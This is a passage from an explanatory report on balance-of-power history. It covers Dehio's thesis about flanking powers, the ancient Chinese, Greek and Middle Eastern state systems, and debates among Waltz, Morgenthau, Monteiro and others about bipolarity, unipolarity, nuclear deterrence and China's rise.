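Other historians doubt parts of Schroeder's account. Schroeder distinguishes the "equilibrium" of 1815 from the "balance of power" of the century before. Kronenbitter, in an essay on writings by the diplomat Friedrich Gentz, finds that this distinction fits the language of the time so poorly that it seems arbitrary. De Graaf (2019), in *Taming the Evil Passions*, describes the balance of power as a revived principle, almost a creed, that the peacemakers of 1814–1815 often linked with moderation. On that reading, the statesmen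 thought of restraint and balance together rather than choosing restraint in place of balance. Sofka also sees more continuity with the old regime than Schroeder does.

Classics of Strategy reports that Schroeder later saw the 1815 settlement as resting on a hegemonic distribution of power, with Britain and Russia each dominant on its own flank and France, Austria and Prussia much weaker between them. If he is right, the flanking powers already outweighed the centre of Europe in 1815, not just from 1945. The shift in power that Dehio described had then largely happened after Napoleon, yet Europe remained at the centre of world politics for another century. Its loss of that position in 1945 may have had less to do with relative strength than with the ruin of the continent and the armies that occupied it.

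Dehio's explanation still holds for the wars against Napoleon and Germany, when restraint had failed and someone had to supply the soldiers. Schroeder shows, however, that Europe needed no rescue for about three generations because no state tried to dominate it. It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the rules and how much from the two strongest powers being largely content with them. The rules did not last. By the 1890s, on Schroeder's account, governments were using their European alliances to compete for position in the rest of the world.

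### Why did nobody balance against the rescuers?

Dehio's mechanism works only if the flanking powers can grow for centuries without uniting the rest of Europe against them. The peace of 1815 is one example of how they did so. Schroeder recounts that Britain kept maritime law off the agenda, refused mediation in its war with the United States, and would not offer colonies in return for French agreement to the continental terms. Its allies accepted this first, then France, then the Netherlands. Continental statesmen left British naval supremacy out of their calculations about Europe.

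This fits the rarity of coalitions against the leading sea power. Levy and Thompson conclude from that rarity that balance-of-power theory holds for Europe and perhaps for some other self-contained continental systems, but not for the global maritime system. In an earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they report that the great powers regularly balanced against land powers that came near to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers.

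The German historians who expected the world to unite against the Royal Navy were therefore applying a rule about land powers to a sea power. Coalitions had seldom formed against sea powers. When war came, the coalition formed against Germany, which had a great army in the middle of the continent.

The threshold for land powers also offers a simpler explanation of the quiet nineteenth century than Schroeder's. Perhaps no grand coalition formed because no state came close enough to hegemony to provoke one. German unification in 1871 is the hardest case to assign to either explanation. Schroeder stresses that France, Austria and Russia accepted a change that endangered all three and made no joint effort to reverse it. He thinks they were probably wrong to do so, and he takes their acceptance as a sign of how strong the habit of accommodation was. Levy and Thompson's result also implies inaction,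 because Germany was then the leading land power but not yet near to ruling Europe. Alliance patterns alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

The remaining case is Russia, which expanded by land. During the Crimean War, British prime minister Palmerston wanted to reduce Russia's territory and power in the name of the European balance, but most of Europe declined to help him. The reason may again be that the country was far from hegemony, since Schroeder argues that Russia never dominated even Central Europe after 1815.

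### Dehio's warning about the future

Dehio did not claim that his pattern would continue. At the end of *Gleichgewicht oder Hegemonie*, written as the Cold War began, he warned readers not to infer the outcome of a future struggle from the outcomes of past ones, or to project forward the trends that happened to stand out in their own day. He was sure only that a shrinking globe tended strongly towards unification, and he would not predict how that might come about.

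He had seen such predictions fail. Hintze and his colleagues had predicted that the European balance would extend to the whole world. In the mid-1920s T. E. Lawrence, the British officer known for his part in the Arab Revolt, suggested that Russia might be next to try for world dominance, after Spain, France and Germany, but Germany made a second attempt first.

The evidence also calls for caution. Kaufman and colleagues point out that scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so European cases can disprove it but can't show that it holds elsewhere. Dehio's version rests on six bids for hegemony in one system, and the later bids weren't independent of the earlier ones because the same flanking powers kept returning with what they had won before.

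### Why 1900 and 1945 are both right

Mackinder's and Dehio's dates for the closing of the world refer to different things. By about 1900 states had claimed nearly all the land, but some great powers could still choose a side. The United States stayed neutral until April 1917, sent an army to Europe, and withdrew after the peace. It was then formally uncommitted again until December 1941, although by the end it was supplying Britain and the Soviet Union. Once it entered, every great power still able to fight was in the war.

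By a strict count, the system closed to new great powers in 1941. Dehio's later date of 1945 is still better, because the closure of 1941 could have been temporary. If the United States had withdrawn after victory, as it did after 1919, Europe would again have had a large uncommitted power across the ocean. This time American forces stayed, Soviet forces held the east, and the two strongest states soon became each other's main opponents, so neither could serve as a reserve against the other. The closure of 1945 therefore reflected a political decision as well as a shift in resources. Because such a decision can change, closure to great powers is less permanent than closure in territory.

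Both World Wars took place between the two closures. Germany could no longer become a world power by taking unclaimed land, and Dehio thought it had gambled on overturning the whole existing order when it could have pursued particular territories. After 1918, with no hope of revenge at sea, German nationalists turned to expansion on the continent, where every gain had to come from a neighbour. Those neighbours could still look to the United States for help, since it was a great power that had not yet taken a side.

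## Did other systems of states fall to one power when no newcomer arrived?

At least one system, ancient China, fell to a single power when no newcomer arrived. The state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE. But China had also kept a balance for long periods without a newcomer's help, and other systems fell to the outsider that had come to help them. The widest evidence comes from nine scholars who looked beyond modern Europe. Their work appears in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and in a book edited by Kaufman and colleagues, which contains the eight full case studies. The cases run from around 900 BCE to around 1900 CE.

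### Testing Waltz's claim outside Europe

Waltz claimed that hegemony had led back to balance in every century we know about. Kaufman and colleagues separated this into a claim about behaviour, that states mostly respond to a threat of hegemony by balancing against it, and a claim about results, that systems therefore usually have two or more leading powers. The first could be right even if the second is wrong, because states might resist as Waltz expected and still lose.

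The results went against Waltz's theory. The editors write that these cases ended in hegemony "over and over again". They could have rejected the theory on that ground alone, but they also asked whether states had tried to balance and failed for reasons the theory leaves out.

The editors proposed several conditions that might decide whether a balance lasts, and two are directly relevant to closure. One is the arrival of new powers, which they took partly from Dehio and extended to any empire that expands overland into new neighbours. The other is administrative capacity, a government's ability to tax, conscript and run the places it conquers. Together they imply that a balance is in most danger when no newcomer can enter and the strongest state governs its conquests well. The editors offered these conditions as propositions to assess, so they need to be tested against the historical cases.

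They found that geography had no consistent effect. The Aegean and the Hellespont hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean to move armies and messages. The city-states of flat Sumer were arguably as hard to absorb into an empire as those of mountainous Greece. A power that relies on distance or water for its safety can therefore lose that protection to a rival with better ships or organisation.

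The table lists the eight cases. Its last two columns are a rough reading of general history, not the editors' own coding.

| System studied | Dominant power | Role of newcomers or powers on the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | The Medes helped Babylon destroy it in 612 BCE |
| Greek city-states, fifth century BCE | None for long | Persia paid for the fleet that helped Sparta defeat Athens |
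| Greek states and kingdoms, around 200 BCE | Rome | Rome was the newcomer |
| Northern India, 600–232 BCE | Magadha, under the Maurya dynasty | Alexander's army turned back before reaching Magadha |
| China, 656–221 BCE | Qin | None stopped Qin's final conquests |
| Rome's own expansion | Rome | Parthia and the larger German tribes stayed outside its control |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas, then Spain | Spain conquered both empires |
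| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China, mostly without conquest | The Manchus conquered China from the north |

Persia comes closest to the role of Europe's flanking powers. It helped Sparta beat Athens in 404 BCE, and when Sparta became too strong, it paid Athens, Thebes and others to fight Sparta. Persia was rewarded with the Greek cities of Asia Minor in the peace of 386 BCE, but Greece itself stayed divided.

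In the Middle East the relief was shorter. After Assyria fell, Media, Babylon, Lydia and Egypt shared the region for about sixty years. Media was a newcomer that had helped restore a balance. Less than a century after it arrived, a second newcomer, the Persians, ended that balance by overthrowing the Medes, who had ruled them, and then conquering the other three powers.

### How Qin conquered the other Chinese states

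Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, dates the Chinese system from 656 BCE, when the state of Qi led an alliance against Chu, its powerful southern rival. For more than three centuries, events went much as Waltz would predict. Jin checked Chu again in 632 BCE. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BCE but overextended itself, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473 BCE. When Wei attacked two neighbours in the mid-fourth century BCE, Qi intervened and defeated it.

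Powers on the edge contributed to this balance. The Chinese chronicles relate that Jin sent an adviser to Wu, in the southeast, in the 580s BCE to teach chariot warfare, so that Chu would have an enemy behind it. Jin and Chu both sought help from Qin, in the far west, during their long contest, and in 505 BCE Qin saved Chu from conquest by Wu. Hui compares Qin's role then to that of a "balancer".

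Qin was weak at the time and lost land to Wei as late as 385 BCE. Its position changed after 356 BCE, when it began reforms mostly copied from earlier great powers but carried much further. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit. It set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages through which the court could reach individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, and made him liable for military service. Soldiers could earn land and honours for victories, and deserters risked torture or death.

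By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE. Between 356 and 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. Qin took nearby territory first and used each gain as a base for the next campaign, which reduced the disadvantage of distance as its armies moved east.

Only eight alliances formed in response to these wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three beat it, but not decisively. Its six rivals, Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao, spent much of their strength fighting one another, and 27 of the 95 wars involved attacks among them. For a long time they also had reason to be unsure which state was the main threat. Qi was stronger than Qin until about 288 BCE, and Qin helped turn the others against Qi. By the time an alliance had ruined Qi in 284 BCE, Qin was clearly the greatest danger, but most of the states that might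 have stopped it were badly weakened.

Zhao was the exception, but it waited too long to oppose Qin. It had created a strong cavalry in 307 BCE but used it to take land from a smaller neighbour and on its northern frontier. In 279 BCE it agreed to stay at peace while Qin attacked Chu. It fought Qin only after Qin attacked it in 262 BCE. Zhao's army held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the army's commander dismissed. Qin then crushed the army.

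Bribery and deceit spared Qin a good deal of fighting. In 312 BCE its king promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (one *li* is about half a kilometre) if Chu would abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu did so but received only six. Chu's furious king launched two badly planned attacks on Qin. Both failed, and Chu lost another 600 *li*, while Qi did not intervene. Qin also killed huge numbers of captured and defeated soldiers, which made it hard for a beaten state to rebuild.

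By 257 BCE Qin held about half of the system's territory. Hui judges that the other six states together could no longer match it, but she warns that this did not make Qin's victory certain. In 247 BCE an alliance drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. It was the only alliance against Qin with a single commander, a general from Wei. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, his king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after that. Qin conquered its rivals one by one between 230 and 221 BCE, and its ruler took the title of First Emperor.

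No outside power intervened in those last wars. There was still open land around the Chinese states, but Qin had conquered the most valuable part, the Sichuan basin, in 316 BCE. The Xiongnu tribes later united into a strong new power on the northern steppe, which soon forced the next Chinese dynasty to send tribute in exchange for peace. But they united around 209 BCE, about twelve years after Qin had conquered the last of its rivals.

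### Did Qin win because the system was closed?

Hui attributes Qin's victory to its strategy and reforms, which overcame both hostile coalitions and the growing difficulty of conquest. Europe did not fall to one power, partly because the states that tried to dominate it were less capable than Qin.

She contrasts Qin's reforms with what she calls self-weakening expedients, which were ways to raise an army quickly without building an administration. The French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed against future taxes and sold public offices. These measures brought in soldiers and money for the next campaign but left the state with debts, corrupt officials and troops who mutinied when their pay was late. They were also hard to stop, because a king could not take back an office without compensating its buyer. Rulers this short of money could win battles but could seldom keep and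 use what they conquered.

Napoleon came closest to Qin's methods, with mass conscription, direct rule and promotion on merit. Hui compares two invasions to show how far he still fell short. Napoleon and the king of Qin each raised about 600,000 men, Napoleon to invade Russia in 1812 and Qin to invade Chu in the 220s BCE. Qin raised its whole army at home, while Napoleon depended on allies for half of his, even though France had perhaps 25 million people and all the Chinese states together had about 20 million. The ancient figures are rough, but the contrast is striking even if they are quite inaccurate. Napoleon's allies could later change sides, and while he still needed their help, he could not treat them as brutally as Qin treated its enemies.

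The timing of Qin's rise supports Hui. Qin was on the same western edge before and after 356 BCE, but its government changed. Closure also can't explain why Qin succeeded where Wei and Qi had failed. For almost two centuries, from Yue's conquest of Wu in 473 BCE to the ruin of Qi in 284 BCE, no newcomer restored the balance, yet no state managed to dominate the rest. A system can also gain great powers by division, as it did when Jin's three leading clans split it into Han, Wei and Zhao in 453 BCE.

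Hui is less convincing on why the European coalitions eventually won. One of her reasons for Napoleon's defeat is that Britain was rich enough to lure away his allies. She traces that wealth to Britain's system of public credit, but Britain was also one of Dehio's flanking powers, with a navy and overseas trade that Napoleon couldn't seize. She says that in the Second World War stronger balancing efforts matched the stronger aggressors, but a large share of that effort was American and Soviet. Her theory explains well how dangerous a would-be hegemon becomes, but in both wars the aggressor's opponents still drew on resources beyond its reach.

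She considers other differences between the two systems. China also had mountain ranges and great rivers, so terrain can't easily explain why only Europe stayed divided. She finds it implausible that ancient Chinese weapons favoured conquest while early modern European artillery favoured defence. She also compares the shared culture of the Chinese states with that of Western Christendom. She does not examine the availability of outside powers in the same way, although this was another large difference. Napoleon faced Britain and Russia, while Qin's last victims had no comparable powers to call on.

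### Rome as rescuer and then hegemon

For most of the third century BCE, Macedon, the Seleucid kingdom in Syria and farther east, and Egypt under the Ptolemies balanced one another in the eastern Mediterranean. Smaller states, including Rhodes, Pergamum and several leagues of Greek cities, survived between them. In 204 BCE, a child inherited the Egyptian throne. According to the Greek historian Polybius, Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III made a pact to divide the child's possessions. Arthur Eckstein's chapter in the book by Kaufman and colleagues covers the crisis that followed.

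Rhodes and Pergamum fought Philip at sea in 201 BCE but doubted they could hold him off for long, and asked Rome for help. Rome met all four tests of an outside reserve. Neither king controlled it, it had just defeated Carthage, and it had fought in Greece before and could get an army there in time. It also proved willing, although the Roman assembly voted against war at first and agreed only at a second vote in 200 BCE.

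Rome's intervention seemed to work at first. A Roman army beat Philip in 197 BCE, Rome declared the Greeks free the next year, and by 194 BCE its troops had gone home. But the Aetolian League, which had fought beside Rome and felt cheated of its reward, invited Antiochus into Greece. Rome came back, defeated him, and in 188 BCE made him give up most of Asia Minor. It gave much of this land to Pergamum and Rhodes and annexed none of it.

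In 168 BCE Rome ended the Macedonian monarchy. In the same year a Roman envoy met a later Seleucid king, Antiochus IV, outside Alexandria and told him to leave Egypt. Polybius says the envoy drew a circle in the sand around the king and demanded an answer before he stepped out of it. Antiochus went home, so Rome was already a hegemon, deciding the foreign policy of a kingdom where it had no garrison. It annexed Macedonia about twenty years later.

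Rome also punished Rhodes, one of the two states that had first asked for its help, for trying to mediate in the last Macedonian war. It took away most of the mainland territory it had given Rhodes and opened a duty-free port on the island of Delos, which drew trade away from Rhodes.

Persia had intervened in Greece for decades without becoming its master, so intervention alone can't explain why Rome did. One likely factor is that Persia had already tried to conquer Greece and failed. Another is that Rome no longer had an equal anywhere. Polybius reports a speech of 217 BCE in which a Greek named Agelaus urged his countrymen to unite because he expected the winner of the war between Rome and Carthage to look beyond Italy and Sicily. Historians disagree about how much of the speech Polybius composed himself, but the reasoning is sound. While Rome and Carthage were fighting, neither could spare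 much force for Greece. After the war ended in 201 BCE, only Rome could act there. Modern Europe usually had more than one strong outsider, and Britain and Russia each had reason to keep the other from dominating the continent.

Like Rome, other outside powers came to rule states they had helped. The Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, allied with the Spanish in 1519 and supplied much of the army that took the Aztec capital two years later. They received privileges from Spain but became subjects of its king. In Italy, the ruler of Milan encouraged the French to invade in 1494, largely because he feared Naples. France took Milan from him five years later, and Spain eventually dominated most of the peninsula.

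The state systems in Greece, Mexico and Italy were all open to outside powers when they fell. This openness did not protect them, because in each case the newcomer was stronger than any state it came to help and no equal rival kept it out.

### What eight cases can and can't show

Nexon (2009) reviewed four books in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that they gave strong grounds to reject the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. In a short post about that review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he added that a weak version of the theory might survive if it kept Waltz's account of the pressures on states but dropped his prediction about how the system ends up.

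Nexon also separates theories of balancing, which explain why states resist a strong power, from theories of power balances, which explain why power is spread among several states. He treats balance-of-power theory proper as distinct from both. The distinction is useful in China's case because its states balanced against Qin, and three of their alliances beat it, but the system still ended under one ruler. Dehio's argument is mainly about power balances. He never held that a balance restores itself from within, so evidence against Waltz does not count against him and, if anything, makes his question more pressing.

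The eight cases are much less useful for deciding whether closure was the cause. Qin had excellent administration, and its rivals kept attacking one another and had no outside power to rescue them. In Europe, the Habsburgs could barely pay their troops, and there were outside powers that could rescue their rivals. Because the two systems differed in so many ways, we can't tell which difference mattered by comparing them. Napoleon's case is more useful, because he governed his conquests better than earlier European conquerors had and still lost to a coalition that included Britain and Russia. But Hui can reply that Napoleon's administration was still far weaker than Qin's.

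The comparison lacks a closed system whose strongest state governed badly. If such systems usually stayed balanced, administration would look more important than closure. Italy between 1454 and 1494 is a fairly close example. Its five main states kept a rough balance on their own until the French arrived, but the balance lasted only forty years, and France, Aragon and the Ottomans were always nearby.

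The eight cases also provide fewer than eight independent tests, because Rome is the conqueror in two chapters and the unified China of the East Asian chapter descends from Qin's conquest. Kaufman and colleagues partly make up for the small number with a larger database covering most of known international history, and count the decades systems spent under each kind of polarity. This count can show how common hegemony has been, but it doesn't identify causes. It also gives long-lived empires more weight, since one that lasts 200 years adds twenty decades to the total even though it is a single outcome.

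Their definition of balance also affects the count. They call a system balanced if it has two or more leading powers, and they group unipolar systems with hegemonic ones. A unipolar system would therefore count as a failure of balance even if no state in it could dominate the rest.

Drawing a system's boundary is even harder. Historians know how each contest ended, so they may be tempted to call a power an outsider if it arrived in time to change the result and an insider if it was among the losers. Qin fits either category. The other states had taken it into account since at least 632 BCE, which makes it an insider, but it sat on the western edge, for centuries joined their wars only intermittently, and later drew on land that none of them could reach. Counting Qin as an insider makes China the clearest example of a closed system falling to one of its members. If Qin was instead a flanking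 power, China resembles Greece, where a state that had once helped to keep the balance ended up ruling everyone.

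## Has the global system kept its balance since 1945 without an outside power?

No state has dominated the world since 1945, even though no outside power remained to prevent it. Until 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union kept each other from hegemony. After the Soviet collapse no likely coalition could match the United States, yet most states went on running their own foreign policies. China then took about three decades to grow into a partial counterweight. Scholars disagreed at each stage about what would come next, and several of the most confident forecasts were wrong.

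### Morgenthau and Waltz on a world of two great powers

Hans Morgenthau, a German-born American scholar, wrote *Politics Among Nations* (1948), for many years the dominant textbook of international relations in the United States. His view of the Second World War was close to Dehio's. He wrote in *Partisan Review* in 1975 that nations completely or largely outside Europe had decided the war. He thought the system that followed was more dangerous than the old one. *Hans J. Morgenthau's Politics Among Nations* (Little, 2014) reconstructs his reasons from the textbook's 1973 edition.

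When there were several great powers, even a small state could shift the distribution of power by changing sides. No government could be sure of its allies, and Morgenthau thought this uncertainty made all of them cautious. With only two superpowers, the loss of a small ally made little difference, so small states could no longer restrain a large one by threatening to leave. They also lost much of their freedom, because a superpower could keep them in its alliance against their will, as the Soviet Union did with Hungary in 1956. No other state was strong enough to act as an independent balancer between the two. The colonial frontier, where the great powers had once spent some of their energy, was also gone.

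Morgenthau also blamed what he called nationalistic universalism, each superpower's belief that its own values should apply to every other nation. Earlier great powers had treated some regions as peripheral, and those regions had kept their own balances. The superpowers' contest reached everywhere, and regional balances became "mere functions of the new world-wide balance". He did not think disaster was certain, and cited the French writer Fénelon, who had argued in the late seventeenth century that two equal states could preserve an equilibrium if at least one behaved with moderation.

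Waltz began with many of the same facts but came to the opposite conclusion. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that two great powers make a system more stable. Each knows who its main opponent is, and neither can leave resistance to a third power, so the buck-passing that ruins coalitions largely disappears. No region is peripheral, because each treats the other's gain anywhere as its own loss and responds early. Morgenthau feared that this would turn local quarrels into superpower contests, but Waltz thought it would stop small gains from adding up to a large one. He accepted that the superpowers would overreact and fight unnecessary limited wars, but he considered this less dangerous than miscalculation between great powers.

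Waltz also thought that superpowers could rely on internal balancing, which means building up their own strength rather than depending on allies. The United States lost China as an ally in 1949 and the Soviet Union lost it about a decade later, but neither loss overturned the balance. Waltz (2000) later wrote that in a system with more great powers, uncertainty about their relative strength multiplies, and it is hard to judge how well a coalition will hold together. Morgenthau expected such uncertainty to make governments careful, whereas Waltz expected it to cause mistakes. It can have both effects, but in July 1914 German leaders took greater risks partly because they hoped Britain would stay out.

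The two superpowers never went to war with each other, which supports Waltz. But the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions of people in the kind of region Morgenthau worried about. Waltz also changed what he meant by stability. Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), points out that in 1964 Waltz's definition covered both how long a system lasts and how peacefully it adjusts. By 1979 it covered only how long it lasts, and in 1993 he called combining the two a mistake.

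Bipolarity did less well by the narrower definition than Waltz had expected. In 1979 he thought the two superpowers would remain the only great powers for a long time, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. It had tried to match American military power with an economy perhaps half as large. Internal balancing had made its allies less necessary, but it also made the balance depend on a single state's ability to keep paying for its military.

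### How nuclear weapons replace outside help, and where they don't

Both superpowers had nuclear weapons for almost the whole period, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace between them resulted from having only two superpowers. Nuclear weapons also changed what a weaker state needs to survive. Before 1945 it had to be able to defeat an invading army, alone or with allies. A nuclear state only has to convince the invader that it would lose more than it gained by winning.

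Suppose a weak state has 100 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and a surprise attack destroys 90 of them. If half of the remaining ten reach their targets, the attacker loses five cities. Few conquests would be worth that, however large the attacker's army. In the example from the first section, the last two independent states could not survive without a rescuer, but either might have prevented its own conquest if it had an arsenal that could survive a first strike.

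An arsenal of this kind does well on the four tests of an outside reserve. The threatened state controls it, need not wait for it to cross an ocean, and has more reason to use it than any distant ally. Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and France tested its first bomb in 1960. China tested its first in 1964, when it was hostile to Washington and had broken with Moscow, so neither superpower was likely to rescue it from the other.

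This protection has limits. The weapons must be able to survive an attack, and Monteiro cites a 2006 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press for the claim that the United States had a chance of destroying even Russia's arsenal in a first strike. Deterrence is also more credible against invasion than against lesser pressure, because few people would believe a threat to destroy cities over a tariff or an uninhabited island. So a dominant state might still steer a nuclear state's foreign policy through trade, finance or threats to its allies.

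Nuclear weapons can deter rescuers too. The United States sent armies to Europe in both World Wars with little risk to its own cities. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO governments have supplied Ukraine with weapons but kept their own armies out of the fighting, largely because they feared nuclear escalation. If Napoleon or Hitler had had nuclear weapons, the flanking powers might have hesitated to intervene. Nuclear weapons reduce the need for outside help among the few states that have them, but can make that help harder for other states to get.

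### What happened when one of the two powers collapsed?

The end of the Soviet Union in December 1991 came close to testing Dehio's fear, because one of the two great powers was gone and no outsider could take its place. If closure leads to hegemony, the United States should have been able to turn its lead into control.

In 1993, Waltz and the political scientist Christopher Layne expected other states to restore a balance soon. Layne predicted that unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010, and Waltz expected Japan and Germany to become normal great powers. Both countries remained American allies instead.

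Wohlforth, one of the editors of the eight-case study of earlier systems, argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that American dominance could last for decades. He thought the United States had passed the threshold beyond which one state's lead makes a counterbalance too burdensome to attempt. Geography helped, because any challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its neighbours long before it could threaten a country across an ocean. This resembles Levy and Thompson's finding that coalitions rarely form against leading sea powers. Wohlforth also expected unipolarity to be peaceful, because no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership, and second-rank powers would do better to side with the United States as long as balancing against it was so difficult.

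Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), admitted that his forecast and Waltz's had been wrong and gave three reasons. They had overlooked that other powers were under pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. They had not seen that internal problems would keep Russia, China, Germany and Japan from taking the Soviet Union's place. And they had not understood that it is harder to balance against a state already dominant than against one still rising. The European coalitions that Dehio studied had all faced rising states, so his cases offer little evidence about how a dominant power loses its position.

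Layne still thought the reasoning behind the forecast was right and that China's rise might gradually be fulfilling it. Waltz had similarly defended the theory by saying that it could predict that a balance would return but not when. This is a reasonable statement of the theory's limits, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because a long imbalance would only show that the balance had not returned yet.

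Layne and Monteiro disagree about whether the United States became a hegemon. Layne says it did, because he defines hegemony as overwhelming military and economic power and the will to use it. Monteiro reserves the word for a state that can control the external behaviour of all others, and describes the United States as the only great power in a system that still had no government above states. This report defines hegemony as control over the foreign policy of most other states, so Monteiro's description fits better. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite American opposition, and France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Layne himself notes that the United States could not make North Korea or Iran stop their nuclear programmes.

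Weak states that had quarrelled with Washington had the most to fear from this situation. After an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said this would never have happened if the Soviets had still been Iraq's patron. Monteiro quotes him in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), a debate about Monteiro's book *Theory of Unipolar Politics*. In the earlier article, Monteiro had counted thirteen years of American war in the twenty-two years after 1989. The period covered less than a tenth of American history but included more than a quarter of the country's years at war.

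Michael Beckley, another contributor to the roundtable, doubts that unipolarity was the cause. He points out that both superpowers regularly clashed with minor powers during the Cold War, and that a state without a rival has less reason to care about distant regions. Counting years also gives a year in Afghanistan the same weight as a year in Vietnam, where far more Americans died. Monteiro has better evidence for a narrower claim, that the United States could attack Iraq without having to worry about how another great power would respond.

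### China's growth inside the system

Wohlforth was right that nobody would soon balance against the United States, but China was already growing into a possible counterweight. By World Bank figures, its economy in 1991 was about 6% as large as the American one at market exchange rates. The International Monetary Fund's estimates of October 2025 put the share at about 63%, down from roughly three-quarters around 2021. From 1991 to 2025, China's output in dollars grew on average about 7% a year faster than America's.

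China's military strength has grown too, but the gap is larger. The table combines the IMF's figures, estimates that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in 2025, and a count of aircraft carriers.

| Measure | United States | China | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2025, market exchange rates | $30.6 trillion | $19.4 trillion | 63% |
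| Output in 2025, adjusted for local prices | $30.6 trillion | $41.0 trillion | 134% |
| Military spending in 2024 | $997 billion | $314 billion | 31% |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles, January 2025 | 3,700 | 600 | 16% |
| Aircraft carriers, end of 2025 | 11 | 3 | 27% |

The spending figures probably understate China's strength, since soldiers and shipyard workers cost less there. They also leave out where the forces are. The United States divides its forces among several regions, while China can concentrate most of its forces near its coast.

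Monteiro tries to explain why China's economy grew so much faster than its military power. By 2015 China's economy was already larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy had ever been, yet China was still a regional military power. He argues in the roundtable that before nuclear weapons, rising states had to match the strongest state's forces to be safe. A nuclear-armed state does not, so it can put its resources into growth and accept a large gap in conventional forces. He therefore thinks American preponderance can last as long as Washington does not try to hold back the economic growth of rising powers and defends the status quo in their regions, neither changing it in its own favour nor withdrawing.

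Beckley objects that if nuclear deterrence is so reliable, it makes conventional war safer and gives China more freedom to use force. He also doubts that China was satisfied with the status quo, given its claims to Taiwan and to territory that half a dozen neighbours also claim. Monteiro emphasised that Chinese military spending stayed at about 2% of output. Beckley replies that spending still grew quickly because the economy did, and that the budget had risen by 170% in a decade. In the late nineteenth century the United States pushed other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere while spending 1% of its output on defence.

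Washington has since dropped the first of Monteiro's conditions by imposing tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018 and controls on exports of advanced chips from 2022. His theory predicts that China will respond by balancing militarily. The timing of China's nuclear expansion supports him, as SIPRI's estimate of its warheads rose from about 290 in 2019 to 600 in 2025. But China had been building up its conventional forces, including its navy and missiles, for years before the tariffs. Beckley described this build-up in 2015, and its timing supports his argument.

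China had long been a candidate for this role. In a 1968 essay described by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy in *balance of power* (2015), Morgenthau imagined China as the most powerful nation on earth. Little notes that by 1973 Morgenthau also thought China could take over the Soviet Union's role. In the early 1990s Japan and Germany looked like better candidates because they were already rich, but neither had nuclear weapons and both relied on American protection. China was poor, but it had nuclear weapons and didn't depend on any other country for its defence.

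### Are there now one, two or several great powers?

In 2023 Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the world was still unipolar, though less completely than in the 1990s. A year later Jennifer Lind, in *Back to Bipolarity*, compared China with the great powers of the past two centuries and concluded that the world again had two great powers. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in January 2025 that unipolarity had been an anomaly and that the world was returning to having several great powers in different regions.

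Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. In the roundtable, Monteiro counts a state as a great power only if it can defend itself and sustain military operations in another major region at a level similar to the strongest state's. He points out that Washington had little need to worry about Beijing's reaction when it decided to invade Afghanistan and Iraq, whereas in the Cold War it had to consider Moscow's reaction almost everywhere. Layne leaves out the requirement to operate in other regions, gives more weight to economic strength, and counts China as a great power. A definition based only on the ability to deter an attack would add Russia and perhaps all nine nuclear states. Monteiro says that such definitions are more or less useful, not right or wrong.

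Monteiro's definition may be too demanding for the question of hegemony. A state can stop another from ruling its region without being able to fight on the other side of the world. China can't protect a government in Latin America from the United States, but it can inflict heavy losses on American forces that intervene near its own coast, and it is too strong for Washington to dictate its foreign policy. It can also offer other states trade, loans and weapons when Washington refuses them, and it is the main American rival in artificial intelligence. This is enough to deny the United States hegemony over Asia, but it gives weak states elsewhere much less protection.

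### Does closure still lead to hegemony?

The period since 1991 counts against any claim that a closed system must end in hegemony. China grew stronger as its population of about a billion people, most of them poor farmers, moved into far more productive work. China was largely cut off from the world economy until its reforms began in 1978, but it was already part of the system by definition, because Washington and Moscow had both had to take it into account since at least its entry into the Korean War in 1950. The world had no unclaimed land or uncommitted great powers left, but it still had places that could become much richer. Mackinder had made a similar point in 1904 when he said that states in a closed world would compete through efficiency.

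It is only one case, however, and the conditions were favourable. China was too large and too well armed to conquer. The United States wanted to stay ahead, and a 1992 Pentagon planning document included the aim of preventing new rivals from emerging, but the country did not try to conquer other great powers. It also supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and bought its exports. Layne suggests that Chinese leaders deliberately closed the economic gap first and put off an arms build-up that might have provoked Washington to act against them early. A dominant state that restricted its rivals' trade from the start might have faced such a counterweight much later, or not at all.

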